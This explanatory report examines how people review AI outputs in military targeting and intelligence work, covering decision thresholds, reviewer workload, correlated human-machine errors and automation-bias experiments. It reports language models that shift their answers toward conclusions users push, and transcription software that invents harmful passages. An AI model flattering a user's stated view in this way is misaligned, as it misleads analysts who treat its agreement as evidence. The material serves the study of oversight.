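This rule is part of the theory of cost-sensitive learning, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how to avoid setting economically incoherent costs. The threshold is 19/20, or 95 percent, if a false alarm is 19 times worse than a miss, and 5 percent if a miss is 19 times worse than a false alarm.

The same score can justify one action and rule out another, because the harm of a mistake depends on the action. A mistaken second look takes an hour of an analyst's time and intrudes a little on someone's privacy, while skipping it could allow an attack. With a threshold of 5 percent, the raw 8 percent flag justifies a second look. Striking an innocent person is much worse, and with a threshold of 95 percent, neither the raw flag nor the 30 percent flag comes close. Phone tapping falls in between. If tapping an innocent person's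 phone is a third as bad as missing a threat, the threshold is 25 percent, so the agency could tap the people whom the independent reviewer kept but not everyone the software flagged.

To raise the share of correct flags from 8 percent to 95 percent in one step, a reviewer who kept 95 percent of the true flags would have to reject all but four or five of the 1,000 false ones. Few checks are that accurate. Under Simpson and Müller's reasoning, a robot that wrongly attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants could be permissible. Meeting that standard would require about 99 percent of identifications to be correct.

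The law of armed conflict doesn't give a number for how certain an attacker must be about a target. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, note that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as one threshold, "certain enough". The cost rule suggests that one number would fit badly, because the harm from a mistake varies from target to target. Under the 2023 revision of the US Defense Department's law of war manual, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, commanders must presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. When 11 software flags in 12 are wrong, a flagged person is still probably a civilian, so it would be strange to treat the flag as enough to overturn the presumption, even though someone could argue that it is information of that kind.

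An agency could use two thresholds, as in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026). The software accepts cases above the upper threshold, rejects cases below the lower one and sends the rest to people, within a fixed budget for review. In that model, false positives come only from cases the software accepts alone, so reviewers never wrongly approve anything. An agency that set its thresholds using this model would send too many doubtful cases to reviewers and trust the results too much.

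### Fourteen minutes per target

Independent evidence takes time to find. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 proposed targets to review in 24 hours and, for illustration, 20 reviewers split evenly between two 12-hour shifts. With ten reviewers always on duty, it has 14,400 minutes of review time, or 14.4 minutes per target if nobody takes a break or briefs the next shift. Requiring two reviewers for each target would leave each reviewer 7.2 minutes per target.

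If a proper check takes an hour, these reviewers can finish 240 of the 1,000 targets. Checking all 1,000 would take 84 reviewers. The headquarters could instead spend five minutes on each of 800 routine targets, which would leave 52 minutes for each of the other 200. This makes sense only if the headquarters uses something besides the software's confidence to choose the routine targets, because otherwise the software's most confident mistakes would get the least attention.

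A short check may find far fewer errors than a full one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model that reviewed AI-written drafts. The model caught 32 percent of the defective drafts when it could look up one item, 48 percent with three lookups and all of them with nine. The test counted each lookup as three minutes, so 14.4 minutes would allow four, and a reviewer with the same success rate would catch roughly half the errors. The test used one model and 25 defective drafts at each level, so it is weak evidence about human targeting staff.

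In the same test, an error that escaped counted as a loss of ten hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when the error rate was above 4.5 percent. If an escaped error counted as 1,000 hours, the break-even rate would be 0.045 percent. A wrongful killing is surely worse than that, so a full check is worth the reviewer's time for almost any lethal target. Only the harm from delay can justify a shorter check, as when a missile launcher will move in 20 minutes. A shortage of reviewers is a reason to hire more or to approve fewer targets.

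### When the reviewer and the software make the same mistake

The 30 percent figure assumed that the reviewer was no more likely to err on the cases the software got wrong. On that assumption, a person and an AI system that each miss many hazards can miss far fewer together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI system that spots 70 percent. Multiplying their miss rates of 20 and 30 percent gives a combined miss rate of 6 percent.

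Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals*, give the more general formula:

P(both wrong) = *e*_H × *e*_M + ρ × √(*e*_H(1 − *e*_H) × *e*_M(1 − *e*_M))

Here *e*_H and *e*_M are the error rates of the human and the machine, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is zero, the formula gives the same 6 percent. When ρ is 0.5, it gives 15 percent, or two and a half times as many joint misses. Guo and colleagues also derive a critical correlation, above which no rule for combining the two answers and their stated confidence can beat the better partner alone. They checked this on 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers. Pairs below the critical value gained 4.2 percentage points in accuracy, and pairs above it gained 0.3, which was not statistically significant. The result applies only to combining existing answers, so a reviewer who orders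 a new satellite pass could still do better.

The reviewer and the software can get the same cases wrong even if the reviewer never sees the software's output. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, attributes this to some cases being harder than others. A blurred photograph of crates, for example, is hard for both the classifier and the analyst. Sharing a source is worse, because a wrong translation of the call about the pipes would mislead everyone who relied on it.

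Adding more reviewers doesn't remove an error that they all share. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026) illustrates this with a model from reliability engineering. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults independently, they both miss 1 percent. If a shared source makes all reviewers miss the same 2 percent, a hundred of them will still miss that 2 percent, and a single extra reviewer with a different source would do better. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), a two-out-of-three vote among AI reviewers failed on 0.4 percent of unsafe tasks, but on 99.6 percent when the reviewers shared one faulty observation.

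People may also mistake two judgements based on the same source for independent confirmation. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider a disease that affects 0.1 percent of people, with a doctor and an AI system that each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy patients. One flag means a 6.5 percent chance of disease, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1 percent. If the doctor and the AI read the same X-ray, the second flag adds little, but a doctor who treats it as independent will still be about 83 percent sure. In the paper's model, when the overlap in information is moderate and the AI is weak, the doctor decides better without the AI's help.

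Showing reviewers the software's answer first can make their errors overlap with its errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that a reviewer's overall accuracy can stay the same while the reviewer agrees with the AI more often both when it is right and when it is wrong. An agency that tracked only its reviewers' accuracy would miss that they had become less useful as a check on the software. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the National Intelligence University, recommends measuring how well people and software perform together, in addition to how well the software performs alone.

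*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models how the order of work affects the share of hazards that engineers find. With its illustrative parameters, an engineer working alone finds 85 percent. An engineer who starts from the AI's list finds 68 percent, partly because the list narrows the search and partly because managers cut the time for a job that looks half done. An engineer who finishes a list and then asks the AI for gaps finds 90 percent. When three engineers and the AI work independently, they find 88 percent together. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84 percent, which is no better than the engineer alone but still far above 68. Asking analysts to record their own view before they see the machine's takes little effort, and in this model it accounts for most of the difference between the AI-first result and the others.

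Better software doesn't necessarily fix the reviewer's mistakes. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models doctors who read breast X-rays with a tool that marks suspicious areas. In its numerical example, the doctors miss 18.9 percent of cancers. Making the tool fail a tenth as often on easy cases, which are 90 percent of the total, lowers this only to 18.7 percent, because doctors miss 14 percent of easy cancers even when the tool marks them. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1 percent. Unless the doctors change too, no improvement in the tool can lower the overall miss rate below the rate at which they miss cancers the tool has correctly marked.

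When the software is much better than the person, the person matters less. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, model an operator who decides whether a weapon should engage what the software has classified as a target. They measure the human share as the fraction of the uncertainty about the final decision that remains once the software's classification is known. When the software is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from everything else, this share falls below 20 percent, even if the operator has separate information and uses it perfectly. The model gives the same share whether the operator must approve each engagement or can only stop it, but it ignores time pressure, which is often the main difference between the two.

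### Unpriced costs and adaptive adversaries

The cost rule depends on how bad killing an innocent person is compared with missing a real threat, and nobody can measure either. A miss might lead to nothing, or to a bombing that kills hundreds. But the rule can be used in reverse, because a decision to strike implies an upper limit on that ratio. A commander who strikes on the raw 8 percent flag is acting as if a wrongful death were less than one-eleventh as bad as a missed threat. At 30 percent, the limit rises to about 0.43. Few commanders would defend the first ratio in public, though some might defend the second. The rule also assumes the only choices are to strike or do nothing, although an agency can often keep watching until it knows more.

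The example's detection rate also holds only if the people under surveillance don't change their behaviour. If half of the real threats the software used to catch learn what triggers it and avoid doing it, the software will flag 45 real threats and the same 1,000 innocent people. The share of correct flags then falls to about 4 percent, below even the 5 percent threshold for a second look. Reviewers would be unlikely to notice, because the number of flags would fall only from 1,090 to 1,045. Checking a sample of the people the software did not flag is good practice, but it works badly when threats are this rare. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of including even one of the 55 threats the software missed, so the agency would probably learn about them from an informant, an ally or an attack.

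## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

To measure how often real reviewers reject wrong advice and keep right advice, researchers give people a task, show them advice that the researchers know is right or wrong, and record who changes their answer. Several teams have done this with officer cadets, military personnel and imagery analysts, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment people gave in to random advice more than half the time, and in another they ignored correct labels. Much of the difference probably depends on whether people could see the evidence for themselves.

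### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested automation bias among cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from an earlier survey of nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

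Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had ten or seven seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own country or to an adversary. A guide listed three features to check: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. In most rounds the participant then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones a feature was completely hidden and participants could not check the advice against the picture.

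When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in 8.3 percent of rounds and the public did so in 18.2 percent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, and their 95 percent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3) do not overlap.

Switching accounts for only some of the errors that would get past a reviewer, though. A person whose first answer was already wrong had no reason to change it when wrong advice agreed with it. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time. The public were right 52 percent of the time, and a coin would have managed 50. Adding the people who would have been wrong anyway to the people who switched gives a rough estimate of how often wrong advice ended in a wrong answer:

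| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds with wrong AI advice in which people switched to it | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rough share of those rounds that ended in a wrong answer | 31% | 66% |

The true figures in the bottom row are probably somewhat higher, since people had less time in the real rounds than in practice. On this estimate, most of the cadets' errors came from their own misreading of the aircraft. An agency that trained its reviewers only to resist automation bias could still let many errors through, because the reviewers were not good enough at the underlying task.

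Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they showed automation bias. I put little weight on that comparison.

The 45 percent is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those rounds. A figure that high must include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

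It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and teaching about AI probably helped, but they did not randomly assign anyone to training. The cadets were also more likely than the public to be men and to have studied science or engineering, and they took the survey in 2025 rather than 2022. They scored better in the practice rounds too. Those scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

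The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training, and it made no significant difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, which it would be in real life if the claims were true. In the experiment, the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, and the cadets had no way to find out. If a contractor exaggerated how well it had tested a tool, officers like these would reasonably believe the claim and trust the tool too much.

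### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about the right amount.

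To test this, the researchers built an index from how much people had heard about AI, their experience with it, and their answers to two quiz questions. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. The figure for the top is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

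A bigger problem is that changing one's answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The advice was as likely to be right as wrong, and the average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right. Someone who does barely better than chance has good reason to trust an adviser who might be trained for the job. The curve therefore shows how willing people were to defer. The later comparison with cadets is a better measure of bias because it counted only switches to wrong answers.

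Horowitz and Kahn also found that people judged humans and software by different standards. Among advisers described as extensively tested, people followed the human analyst most often, but among those still in training, they followed the AI more. People also switched more in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI.

### Whether people can see for themselves

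In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 people to act as a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images of places for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants decided which symbol it had carried, heard a humanoid robot's opinion, decided again, and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

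The participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 percent. Their first answers had been right 72.1 percent of the time. After the robot disagreed, 53.8 percent of their final answers were right, little better than chance.

These figures imply that participants gave up roughly 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they had made a mistake. But they started with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so following random advice lost them far more right answers than it gained. When there are two possible answers and the adviser judges independently, switching improves accuracy only if the adviser is right more often than you are. Participants had no evidence that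 the robot was right more than 72 percent of the time. They seem to have doubted themselves instead. Before hearing the robot, people who switched had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for people who kept their answers.

Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference. In a second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike virtual robot only modestly more than the least humanlike one, and they again reversed most of the decisions the robot disagreed with. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to imitate how armed forces identify targets.

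Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found almost the opposite in 2024. They showed 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past a friendly soldier. The trainees controlled a gun with a computer mouse and had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. In some clips the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera, and in others either a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

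Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly. Correct labels could have helped, because in one series of clips the trainees did much worse when the stranger held a camera than when the stranger held a rifle. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees may have ignored all the labels because they had been warned that the labels might be wrong, and that people tend to trust their own eyes. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

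The Australian trainees could look at the stranger's hands for the whole clip, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a briefly shown symbol. The people and tasks differed in other ways too, so this comparison can only suggest an explanation. If that explanation is right, the reviewers most vulnerable to bad advice in the Orsa case are those with the least access to the photograph. The imagery analyst who has the picture of the ship's deck is in a similar position to the trainees, while a commander who has only the sentence "the crates are very likely missile canisters" is more like Holbrook's participants.

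### Approving strikes and weighing lives

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is about the commander's decision. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, says that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

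This is good evidence against officers automatically preferring a machine's advice. It is weaker evidence that they check that advice properly, because the experiment compares two sources of advice. An officer who approved nine out of ten human nominations and eight out of ten from software, without reading either kind of file, would look averse to algorithms in an experiment like this but would still be approving strikes without checking them. To find out whether participants trusted the software too little or too much, researchers would need strikes for which they already knew the right decision. They would need the same to judge the effect of the extra detail, which changed how much participants trusted the software relative to human officers. The detail could have improved participants' judgement or made them more willing to approve bad strikes.

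Some decisions have no right answer to compare people's choices with. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with an adviser. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an invented war in which they had to choose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They chose first without advice, then after written advice to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians, and finally after advice to protect civilians.

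Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after the first piece of advice. They included 20 of the 41 advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human, almost the same proportion. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half returned to their original answer. Every cadet got the same advice in the same order and no group went without it, so some may have changed their minds only because they were asked again. Still, the result is worrying for judgements of proportionality because it suggests that an officer's answer could depend on which consideration the software presented last. Tossell and colleagues recommend that such tools present the competing values together. For the Orsa, that would mean putting the crew's lives and the danger from the missiles on the same page.

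### Ways to make reviewers catch more errors

One popular safeguard is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In Siddique's model of engineers looking for hazards, this order of work accounted for most of the benefit. The experiments are less encouraging. Horowitz and Kahn, Holbrook and colleagues, and Tossell and colleagues all made participants commit to an answer first, and many still abandoned it. More might have done so if they had seen the advice first, but none of the three experiments had a comparison group that did. The tasks also differed. Siddique's modelled engineers had to search for problems, and seeing a list early can narrow a search, whereas Holbrook's participants only had to choose between two answers.

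Recording a first answer is still useful as evidence. Holbrook and colleagues needed both the first and final answers from every round to calculate how many right answers people gave up. An agency that kept both could do the same when the truth came out, for example when a navy opened the crates.

However, the reviewer should probably not show the software that first answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading language models on synthetic data with known answers. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions often shifted most when the researchers pushed them towards a conclusion. If an analyst types "I think these are missile canisters, do you agree?", the model's agreement may be very weak evidence that the analyst is right.

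Explanations have had mixed results. In an experiment by Hood, analysts with a background in satellite imagery counted four-door cars in four blurry satellite pictures. They saw suggested counts, supposedly from an AI, that Hood had generated at random around the true numbers. One group saw only the suggested counts. The other also saw a table of invented statistics for six models and learned how to work out which model fitted best. The second group miscounted by an average of 3.94, compared with 6.06 for the first.

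That is a real gain in accuracy, but its cause is unclear. Both groups followed the suggestions to about the same extent, so the gain did not come from relying more on the software. The table contained nothing about the picture that would help anyone find a car. Perhaps working through it made analysts more careful. Only 47 of the 75 people who started the experiment finished it, which is another reason not to base a policy on this result.

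Hood's next experiment used 124 current and former business analysts and editors from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who counted spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. Half of them could choose between the simple and the detailed format, and 68 percent of those chose the simple one. People who could choose did as well with the simple format as people without a choice did with the detailed one. Of those who could choose, 89 percent finished, compared with 45 percent of those who couldn't. This makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret, because the people who stayed when they had no choice may have been unusually patient. The high dropout rate among people without a choice is still useful to know, because analysts who can't easily leave their jobs could stop paying attention instead.

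Romeo and Conti concluded in a 2025 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that the designs most effective against automation bias get people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. That fits the Israeli result, in which more detail raised relative trust, and it is a reason to prefer a link to the original intercept over a paragraph justifying the software's translation.

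Warning people that software can be wrong is easy, but the effects have been unpredictable. Holbrook's robot described itself as fallible and said that the final decision was up to the participant, but most people still deferred to it. Dobos and colleagues gave a similar warning, and the trainees ignored good labels as well as bad ones. A general warning cannot help a reviewer decide which output to doubt. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, saying that the AI was extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points through increased trust alone, since the advice was no better.

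Information about the AI's uncertainty in a particular case should be more useful, but its format may affect people's decisions in unexpected ways. In two of Hood's experiments, 103 and 157 online participants used fake posters and an AI recommendation to decide whether to produce films. The recommendation gave a probability either in words ("likely") or as a number ("75-percent probability"). Participants whom Hood had led to feel like novices, but not those led to feel like experts, accepted more recommendations when the format changed between practice and the real task. The effect was weak and choosing films is very different from judging intelligence, but the finding could matter to agencies that use ODNI's verbal scale, because their software may soon give them many numerical probabilities.

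A second opinion that contains no information can create false confidence. When Holbrook's robot agreed with people at random, they kept their answer 98.8 percent of the time and reported an average of 16 percent more confidence. An agency that used a second AI to confirm the findings of a first could give its analysts the same false confidence. None of these experiments compared one independent human reviewer with two, so the case for a second reviewer still rests mainly on the calculation that two people who make different errors are less likely to both be wrong.

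All the experiments on accuracy used planted errors, since the researchers had to know when the advice was wrong. An agency could do the same by adding known mistakes to reviewers' queues and removing them before anybody acted on the results. It would need a lot of them, because out of 20 planted errors, a reviewer who accepts 8 percent would let through one or two and a reviewer who accepts 18 percent would let through three or four, which is too close to tell them apart. Pooling a whole team's results would work better. These experiments didn't test whether reviewers become more alert when they know that some errors are planted.

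The evidence on training consists of the difference between the cadets and the public, which is encouraging but could have causes other than training. An academy could find out fairly easily whether training works by teaching half of a class about automation bias, testing everyone, and then teaching the other half. It should also test whether the trained cadets still accept correct advice, because a course that made them reject all advice would lower the rate of automation bias too.

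Reviewers also need work they find tolerable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Others were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases, or on tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Concentrating on borderline cases is a reasonable strategy, but intelligence reviewers who chose the easy material would leave blurred photographs and bad recordings to the software. The participants also wanted clearer responsibilities, more insight into how the AI reached its marks, and colleagues to talk to.

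### Scoring people and software together

Holbrook's drone task shows why Hood wants agencies to score people and software together. Participants were right 72 percent of the time on their own, and the robot's opinions were worthless. Because the robot disagreed with them in half of the rounds, the two together were right only about 63 percent of the time. Testing the robot alone could not have shown how much it lowered people's accuracy.

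Asking users how much they rely on AI advice isn't a good substitute for measuring it. In both of Hood's experiments with agency staff, people who saw only the simple suggestion believed they relied on it more than the others did, but their answers were no closer to the suggestion. If people misjudge their reliance on a tool after four short tasks, an agency probably won't learn much from a year-end questionnaire.

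*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that an intelligence agency could adapt. Each participant answered eight questions with help from a language model. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources, so that each participant saw every combination once. They recorded how far people relied on the model's answer and whether their final answer was right. This lets them tell whether a feature helps people spot wrong answers or makes them trust every answer more. An agency could take its questions from old cases whose outcomes are now known, provided the model had not seen those cases in training.

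An agency would also need to know how well its analysts do alone, which may change once they have used the tool. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified ambiguous items with help from a biased AI. When the researchers took the AI away, participants kept making its errors, and the bias spread to items that were evenly balanced. The researchers think people had learned a new way of classifying from the AI's output. If so, taking an analyst off the crate detector for a week would not necessarily make them an independent reviewer. The best reviewer might be someone who has never used the software, and such people may become harder to find each year.

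Of these experiments, only Hood's used staff with experience in intelligence agencies. The tasks were counting cars and typing errors, which have right answers that a careful person can find. Checking a language model's draft assessment is different, because the reviewer has to notice a missing alternative or an assumption stated as fact. None of the experiments above measured how often an analyst would notice these problems. An agency that relies on human review of AI drafts should therefore test that review with its own analysts before assuming that it works.

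### From the laboratory to the operations room

The error rates in these experiments should not be used directly in planning. One reason is that the advice was wrong about half the time, and software that inaccurate would not be put into service. Real tools are right much more often, which may make reviewers perform worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The cadets' 8.3 percent could therefore be too low for officers who have watched a tool get hundreds of cases right in a row.

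Fatigue probably has a similar effect. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole survey, while a targeting shift can last 12 hours. On the other hand, the cadets had only seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft, and an imagery analyst with half an hour and a second picture should do much better. Time pressure varies so much between real operations that neither figure is a good guide to all of them.

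The effect of real stakes is harder to predict. Holbrook's participants were more reluctant to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so even a simulated killing made people somewhat careful. A real killing might make them more careful, but it might also make a machine's recommendation more attractive by giving the officer a way to share the blame. The Israeli study is more realistic than most because it recruited people from a military that uses such systems. However, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes it as an "experimental survey", and people answering a survey know that researchers will read their answers and that nobody will die.

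Surveys also leave out the influence of the organisation. A cadet who rejects the AI's advice in an experiment doesn't have to explain the decision to a colonel and won't fall behind a quota. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the commanders who wrote the procedures, even if no individual operator is biased. Secrecy could add to the problem, because a reviewer without clearance for the original source has nothing to check the advice against, like the drone players.

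The comparisons within an experiment are more likely than the percentages to apply in an operations room. People there are unlikely to resist bad advice better after losing access to the evidence, and a reviewer who cannot identify an aircraft in a quiet classroom is unlikely to manage it on a night shift. Those findings are enough to justify giving reviewers the original material and testing their skill at the task without the software.

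The aircraft task could not test what happens when software gives no advice and the person fails to act, because Kahn and colleagues let participants change their answers only after showing them advice. This may be the more common kind of error in collection. If the program never flags the Orsa, no reviewer gets the chance to disagree.

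## Tests and field trials of AI on intelligence tasks

The software's error rate varies greatly between tasks, so reviewers have more mistakes to catch in some than in others. Finding objects in images is the easiest task to score, because someone can check the image again. Hardly anyone has scored software on judging what an armed group intends. Officials tend to announce how much faster their staff now work or how many people use a tool. These figures may well be accurate, but they don't measure how often the software makes errors.

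### Translating and sorting

Agencies intercept more calls than their linguists can listen to, so software transcribes and translates them and a search selects the ones worth human review. Defense One reported that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists language translation among them. Neither source includes an error rate.

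Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested transcription, one step of this process, on public recordings. They ran thousands of clips of English speech through OpenAI's Whisper, and about 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had spoken. The rate was somewhat higher for people with aphasia, a language disorder, who tend to pause for longer. Nearly four in ten of the invented passages were harmful, for instance because they described violence.

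Newer software may well invent passages less often than 1 in 100, but even a low rate matters when a search looks for the kind of passage that the software sometimes invents. Suppose an agency transcribes 100,000 calls, 20 of which really mention a weapon, and the software invents such a mention in 1 call in 2,000. The search would return the 20 calls that mention a weapon and 50 that don't. A linguist can identify the false results in an afternoon by playing the recordings.

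### Finding objects in imagery

The public record is best for imagery, mostly because of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Analysts had too much imagery to review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's pictures.

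Much of what the public knows about Maven's accuracy comes from the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who published a history of the project in 2026. Two reviews of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) and *Point, click, destroy*, repeat several of its figures. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* covers the first trials. Bloomberg published the best-known comparison of Maven with people in February 2024, and the news platform Nordot also carried it.

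| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video, first week of combat trials, 2017 | About 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and buildings | Trajectory Magazine |
| Drone video, early operations | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Tanks in several kinds of imagery, published 2024 | Soldiers 84%, Maven about 60% | Nordot |
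| The same task in snow | Maven 30% | Nordot |

The top two rows could both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose a drone films 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also labels 100 rocks and sheds as vehicles. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, yet 56 percent of its labels are wrong. Anyone who quotes an accuracy figure for such a system should say whether it is the share of vehicles found or the share of labels that are correct. Kraus reports that the first special operators to get the software, in Somalia, found it useless and disconnected it. Later, during a raid, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

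The comparison of 84 and 60 percent doesn't include the soldiers' accuracy in snow, the number of false labels, or the accuracy of soldiers working with the software. The formula for correlated errors gives a rough estimate of the last. If the soldiers and the software made independent errors, both would be wrong on about 6 percent of tanks. With a correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong on about 15 percent, hardly better than the soldiers' own error rate of 16 percent. Snow and blur make pictures harder for both, so the correlation is probably well above zero.

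These numbers are now nearly three years old, and 60 percent almost certainly understates what current software can do on familiar ground, though it is hard to say by how much. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no figures. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the agency, refers to models that outperform people working alone, also without figures. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, is more cautious, saying that algorithms can beat people on scale but not necessarily on accuracy. The Department of War's Office of Inspector General has examined how the agency took over Maven, but its report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration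 of Maven*, is classified.

The NGA director said analysts got through 40 percent more imagery in a year with Maven's help, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. That is a benefit if nobody would otherwise have looked at the extra images. The figure doesn't show how many objects the analysts missed, or whether they looked less closely at each image.

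The drop in accuracy from 70 to 30 percent between Afghanistan and the Philippines is probably the most useful result for anyone planning human review. The software had learned to detect people against dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines they walked in front of green jungle. In Ukraine it had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images. In the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that staff gathered new satellite pictures and had the software retrained overnight on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv. Accuracy figures should therefore be reported with where and when they were measured. Software is likely to be at its worst in the first weeks of a war in a new region, when commanders will also be in the greatest hurry. An agency with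 few reviewers should assign more of them to the new region during those weeks and move them elsewhere as local test results come in.

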